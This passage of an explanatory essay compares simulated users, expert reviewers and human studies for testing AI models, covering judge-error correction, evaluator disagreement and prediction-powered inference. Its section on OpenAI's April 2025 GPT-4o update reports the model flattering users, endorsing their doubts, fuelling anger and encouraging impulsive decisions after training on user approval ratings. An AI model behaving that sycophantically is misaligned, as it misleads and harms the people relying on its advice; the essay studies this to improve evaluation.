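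The real users' ranking is also uncertain. It comes from about 1,000 further sessions per assistant, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the users' reactions. The satisfaction score counts accepting a response or ending the session as positive, and correcting or rejecting a response as negative, so a user who gave up and left would raise the assistant's score.

### How much real data a check needs

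The best case for optimism is that developers can now measure realism and are improving it. AutoSim's results show that training can remove an error in a test's findings as well as a difference in style. UserLM-8B outperformed a smaller version on all six of its developers' measures, and its training took less than ten days on four graphics processors, so there is room to scale up. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) addresses simulated users' habit of constant praise. It checks whether they criticize the assistant where real users did, in 4,000 WildChat conversations kept out of training. Developers can then use planted faults to find out which checks to trust.

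Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta puts this idea into practice. They treat the simulated user as part of a measuring instrument. Before its conversations count, it has to show that it keeps to the intended task and behaves stably. The judge needs checking too, because its errors distort the results in a predictable way:

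$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

Here $p$ is the true share of conversations with a failure, and $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the share that the judge is expected to flag. TPR is the share of real failures that it flags, and FPR is the share of sound conversations that it flags by mistake. If TPR is 80% and FPR is 20%, cutting the true failure rate from 30% to 20% lowers the measured rate only from 38% to 32%. Someone who knows both rates can correct for this. Luo and Gao have people audit the system repeatedly, because the rates can shift whenever the product, its users or the underlying model changes. But the correction only accounts for the judge's mistakes, and $p$ still leaves out any failure that simulated users never trigger.

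Skeptics can reply that every check of realism needs fresh real sessions from the field or group in question. A simulator's success at imitating one kind of user is weak evidence that it can imitate another, as UserLM-8B's trouble on τ-bench suggests. Liu and colleagues, whose realsim comparison covered 16 domains, also conclude that some may need their own simulators. AutoSim's "real users" were the organizers of a search competition, who wrote the messages themselves, so its realism has not been tested against ordinary searchers. Developers also need to train and check a simulator on separate conversations, since one that has memorized its examples would otherwise pass.

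This reply is more damaging where real conversations are scarce. A company with a popular assistant already has them in its logs. Zhou and colleagues used 351 sessions to check individuals and populations, a modest number for a simulator that may later hold 100,000 conversations. Their ranking check took about 9,000 more, far more than could be collected by a legal clinic with confidential files or any group with only a few dozen willing participants.

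Naous and colleagues hope that others will adapt UserLM to particular groups, such as non-native English speakers in the Middle East, using less data than a new simulator would need. They did not test this. Even if it works, checking the adapted simulator would still require real conversations from the group.

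## The limits of human studies and how to combine the methods

Nearly every check on a simulator measures it against real people. But people are expensive, disagree with one another, and behave differently when studied, so a tester who replaces simulated users with a few real ones introduces different errors.

### Experts who watch the same recording

Usability researchers have measured expert disagreement by giving several evaluators the same material. In a study by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators separately analyzed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they listed 93 problems. Only 20% appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Leaving out one evaluator would have lost about eleven problems on average.

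Even experienced evaluators differ in which problems they report and how severe they consider them. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 experienced professionals analyze recordings of five users. On average, each reported about a third of the problems that their group found. For problems that at least one colleague considered serious or critical, the share was 50% in one group and 40% in the other. For 24% to 30% of the problems that several evaluators reported, one evaluator rated the problem critical and another rated it minor. A developer who fixes only critical faults would therefore fix different faults depending on which evaluators it hired.

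*The evaluator effect* (2003) reviewed eleven studies and found that the average agreement between two evaluators of the same system ranged from 5% to 65%. Evaluators disagree partly because it is unclear what the user is trying to do and what counts as a problem. Clearer criteria should help, but the review concludes that some disagreement will remain and that the simplest remedy is to use several evaluators.

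Experts who grade AI conversations can disagree substantially. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI responses about mental health on eight criteria. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The differences were systematic because each psychiatrist applied their own coherent clinical philosophy, so an average of their scores might not reflect any of their professional opinions.

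How well experts agree also depends on the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, agreement between experts was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsement. Only 60 items had ratings from two experts, so the figure for endorsement could be as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.64.

Averaging ratings from more experts makes them more reliable, but it can't make up for conversations that lack the behavior being rated. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), eight to ten experts rated each transcript of Japanese counseling sessions in which AI played both counselor and client. On four of the five scales, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26, while the averaged ratings reached 0.79 to 0.84. On the fifth, which concerns how the counselor handles a client's arguments against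 changing, the average reached only 0.30 because the simulated clients resisted so little that the experts had hardly anything to rate.

### Small samples that soon go out of date

Panels of that size are hard to recruit. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) dropped a planned analysis because it had only 23 responses from therapists. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for an update described in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), but few developers can reach that many. Even ordinary user studies are too slow for day-to-day work. Richards and Wessel point out that developers constantly adjust an assistant's instructions and can't run a study after each change.

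Using simulation to decide how many people to recruit can result in a study that is too small. Simulated participants tend to exaggerate the difference between two conditions, and a bigger difference takes fewer people to detect. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), the effects from interview-based simulations suggested recruiting 3 to 20 people per condition. Detecting the real effects would have taken 21 to 145, excluding one study in which people showed almost no effect. A developer who trusted the simulated figure would probably miss a real improvement and conclude that the new design didn't help.

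A small pilot can also miss the same problems its designers miss. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) note in *UnexpectedParrots* that this happens when researchers recruit pilot participants from their own circles. Participants may also guess what a study is about, or give the first acceptable answer to finish sooner. People acting out a need, as in the role-played bookings and medical scenarios, don't face the consequences of following the advice.

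Findings about how people react to an assistant go out of date when the assistant changes. OpenAI says it released five major updates to one ChatGPT model, GPT-4o, in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A study that takes three months to recruit specialists may describe a version that is no longer in use. A new version can also reverse a finding rather than just weaken it, as when the trained writers rejected AI prose but preferred it after the model was fine-tuned.

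### The GPT-4o update that users liked

One of those updates is the best-documented case of a company weighing experts' unease against favorable numbers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing it.

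Before a release, OpenAI runs automatic tests on fixed datasets. Experts on its staff also talk to the model, and a small number of users try it in an A/B test, which records their ratings, preferences and usage. In this case the automatic tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts, however, said that its behavior felt "slightly off". They had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the experts' vague warnings against the positive results and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

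The A/B test was also a study with people, so this case does not show that human judgment beats automation. Its participants were real users with their own concerns, which most studies in this field lack. The test failed because it relied on users' approval to detect a fault that itself wins approval. That approval may also have helped cause the fault, since OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. Real users probably elicited the failure many times, but nothing in the test could detect it.

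The expert testers came closer, but they were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how a model should behave. Someone checking a model's style is unlikely to write to it as a person would after a fight with their family. OpenAI says people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was not yet a primary focus.

The case also doesn't show that a company should stop a release whenever a tester feels uneasy. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well, so an outsider can't tell how reliable this warning was. The company lacked a way to investigate it. If someone had turned "slightly off" into a specific complaint, such as praise for a plainly bad plan, the team could have compared how often the old and new versions did this. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems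 even when the A/B results look good.

### Turning a complaint into a test

That missing step suggests a way to combine the methods. For an assistant that gives personal advice, it might work as follows:

1. People from the intended population use the assistant for their own concerns. Reviewers read the conversations that users liked as well as those they disliked, and describe each failure in words.
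2. Specialists turn each description into a test. They decide which plans are dangerous, what an acceptable reply must contain and what kind of pressure from the user brings out the fault. At least two of them label the same examples, so that they discover any disagreement before it ends up in the scores.
3. Simulated users bring many variations of the situation to the current assistant and to a repaired one. This estimates how often the failure occurs under the conditions the specialists described, and whether the repair works.
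4. New participants use the repaired assistant. Their results show whether the simulation was accurate, and their complaints may start the process again.

The participants in the last step must be new, for the same reason that developers train and check a simulator on separate conversations. Richards and Wessel also want developers to repeatedly compare their simulated users and automated judges with pilot user studies, and to revise the personas as they learn more.

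One check is not enough, because small changes to a simulator can alter its results. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulated shopper to be less polite, the assistant's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. A larger change can reverse a decision. Zhu and colleagues had simulated clients judge two revisions of a business contract, one with new payment and liability terms and one with new liability terms alone. Clients with detailed personas accepted the first 17 percentage points more often than the second, while clients without them accepted it 15.5 points less often. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not be the only cause, but a company that had run only one of them would have had no reason to doubt the result.

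Researchers can also run simulations before a human study to find flaws in its design. The tool by Hazra and colleagues gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated participants and examines how they interpret each question before answering. One draft asked how often people had encountered AI-generated content in the past month. A simulated participant who knew little about AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they would notice it, while a knowledgeable one answered "often". The question mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they can spot. It needs rewording even if real people would answer differently, so the simulation can be useful here without being accurate. In a comparison with pilot studies on people, the tool produced more and better new criticisms for a similar or smaller budget.

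Using simulated people to decide which effects to test is riskier. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a large replication project in which language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A team that screened ideas this way could spend its human sessions testing for effects that don't exist.

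### JumpStarter: six experts, ten users and 300 simulations

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined all three kinds of participant to test JumpStarter, a planning assistant that breaks a personal goal, such as moving to a new apartment, into smaller tasks. It asks for missing information, selects what is relevant to each task and reuses earlier drafts.

The six experts had each recently applied for a fellowship, gotten a driver's license or organized a team event. They compared versions of the system and preferred the one with all three features. This kind of expertise helps people spot a missing step. But someone who already has a license also knows what information the assistant needs, which a first-time applicant may not.

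The ten users then brought their own goals, so they did not have to act out a script. Each spent up to 25 minutes with JumpStarter and up to 25 with ChatGPT. They rated JumpStarter's plans 5.9 out of 7 on average and ChatGPT's 3.3. All ten were college students who knew ChatGPT well, and Zhang and colleagues say the study establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

For the simulation, the team derived ten personas from the users' sessions, added ten variants and combined them with 60 goals. This made 1,200 profiles, but the cost limited the main test to 300. The team also adjusted the simulated users' decisions to match logs from the real users. An automated judge scored the results. On 20 outputs from the human study, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the users' ratings.

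JumpStarter scored 4.27 in the simulation and ChatGPT scored 3.75, a much smaller difference than in users' ratings of the plans, although the simulated score also covers other qualities. The larger number of runs allowed comparisons with many alternatives, including a single prompt that asked GPT-4o to split up the goal and draft everything at once. JumpStarter lost to this prompt on 31% of the profiles, and on 40% of those with users who volunteered little about themselves. When asked to help declutter a home office, JumpStarter produced four overlapping drafts with gaps still to fill in, while the single prompt produced one usable checklist.

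Ten users with ten different goals could hardly have revealed this pattern. Finding it by simulation was useful, and it qualifies the idea that only people find new failures. The fault is easy to verify by reading the drafts, but we don't know how much it would bother real users, because Zhang and colleagues didn't go on to recruit new participants. They based their personas, their adjustments and their check of the judge on the same ten students.

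### What 200 human sessions are worth

When a test includes both people and simulated users, a statistical method called prediction-powered inference can combine the results. It starts with an estimate from a large set of simulated results and corrects it by the simulation's average error on a small sample that has both kinds of result.

Suppose 200 people use an assistant, and for each of them a simulated user with the same task and profile does too. The assistant fails in 18% of the human sessions and 14% of the matching simulated ones. In 10,000 more simulated sessions, with the same mix of tasks and users, it fails in 15%. The pairs show that the simulation is four points too low, so the corrected estimate is 19%. In symbols,

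$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{S}_N + (\bar{Y}_n - \bar{S}_n)$$

where $\bar{S}_N$ is the failure rate in the large simulation, and $\bar{Y}_n$ and $\bar{S}_n$ are the rates for the people and their simulated partners. As Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, the simulator can be biased without biasing the answer, because the same bias appears in the pairs and cancels out on average.

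The correction has random error of its own, however, and a poor simulator can add more noise than it removes. Hullman and colleagues describe a version with a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_n)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. If simulated sessions are unlimited, $\bar{S}_N$ has no random error, and the variance of the estimate is

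$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_S + \lambda^2\sigma_S^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the human and simulated outcomes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them across pairs. The variance is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_S$, where it equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. A study with $n/(1-\rho^2)$ people and no simulation would have the same variance.

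| Correlation $\rho$ | 200 human sessions are worth | 95% margin around an 18% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±5.3 points |
| 0.3 | 220 | ±5.1 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±4.6 points |
| 0.8 | 556 | ±3.2 points |

Combining the two methods helps when the simulated user tends to fail in the same sessions as its human partner, even if its average failure rate is wrong. The benefit also depends on how much weight the simulation gets. If the correlation in the example were 0.3, applying the full correction would give the precision of only about 157 human sessions, which is worse than ignoring the simulation. The best weight would be about a third, which gives an estimate of 18.3%.

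Published results are mostly near the top of the table. In the tutoring and document-writing study, simulated and human ratings of single conversations correlated at 0.27 to 0.36, which would make 200 human sessions worth roughly 216 to 230. The near-zero slopes for identifying conditions in the Oxford medical trial suggest almost no gain there. Gains were also small when Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions about opinions and health from two large American surveys. When estimating averages, models trained on earlier answers added the equivalent of 7% to 12% more respondents, and language models added less than 3%. Hullman and colleagues report a study in which 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas made 10,000 human ones worth at most 11,275.

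Researchers who have collected enough human data to correct a simulation of ordinary users often no longer need the simulation. At the $5.33 to $6.50 paid per conversation in the tutoring and writing study, the 20 extra sessions gained at a correlation of 0.3 would cost about $107 to $130 to run with people, probably less than building the simulator. If each session needs an oncologist, even a small saving may be worthwhile. By the rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), predictions reduce the number of people required by about $\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.3 saves 9% and one of 0.8 saves 64%.

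Small groups benefit less than this suggests. The pairs have to come from the population the estimate describes, so errors measured on general users can't correct a simulation of older dialect speakers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* finds that its formulas become unreliable with fewer than 20 human cases. Reaching 20 doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the minimum number depends on the outcome, the subgroup and how the sample was drawn.

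### Why better estimates do not reveal new failures

Prediction-powered inference needs a recorded outcome for every paired session, so someone must decide beforehand what to count. If nobody is checking for sycophancy, a flattering reply is recorded as a success for both the real and the simulated user. The correction is then zero, and the combined estimate is precise but misses the failure. If OpenAI had applied the method to users' approval, it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the faulty model.

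If testers record the failure but simulated users never trigger it, $\bar{S}_N$ and $\bar{S}_n$ are both zero. The formula with a weight then returns the human result, so the estimate from 200 sessions is no more precise than it would be without the simulations.

With a correlation of 0.8, a study of 200 people is "worth 556 sessions" only for estimating average outcomes. The correlation doesn't make those people more likely to run into a rare failure. In the earlier example, a failure affects only a small group and turns up in one general session in a thousand. Two hundred people have an 18% chance of running into it at least once, while 556 people would have a 43% chance. The extra simulated sessions might reveal it if the simulator can trigger it and someone reads the transcripts, as happened with JumpStarter's overlapping drafts. Otherwise the tester needs people from the affected group.
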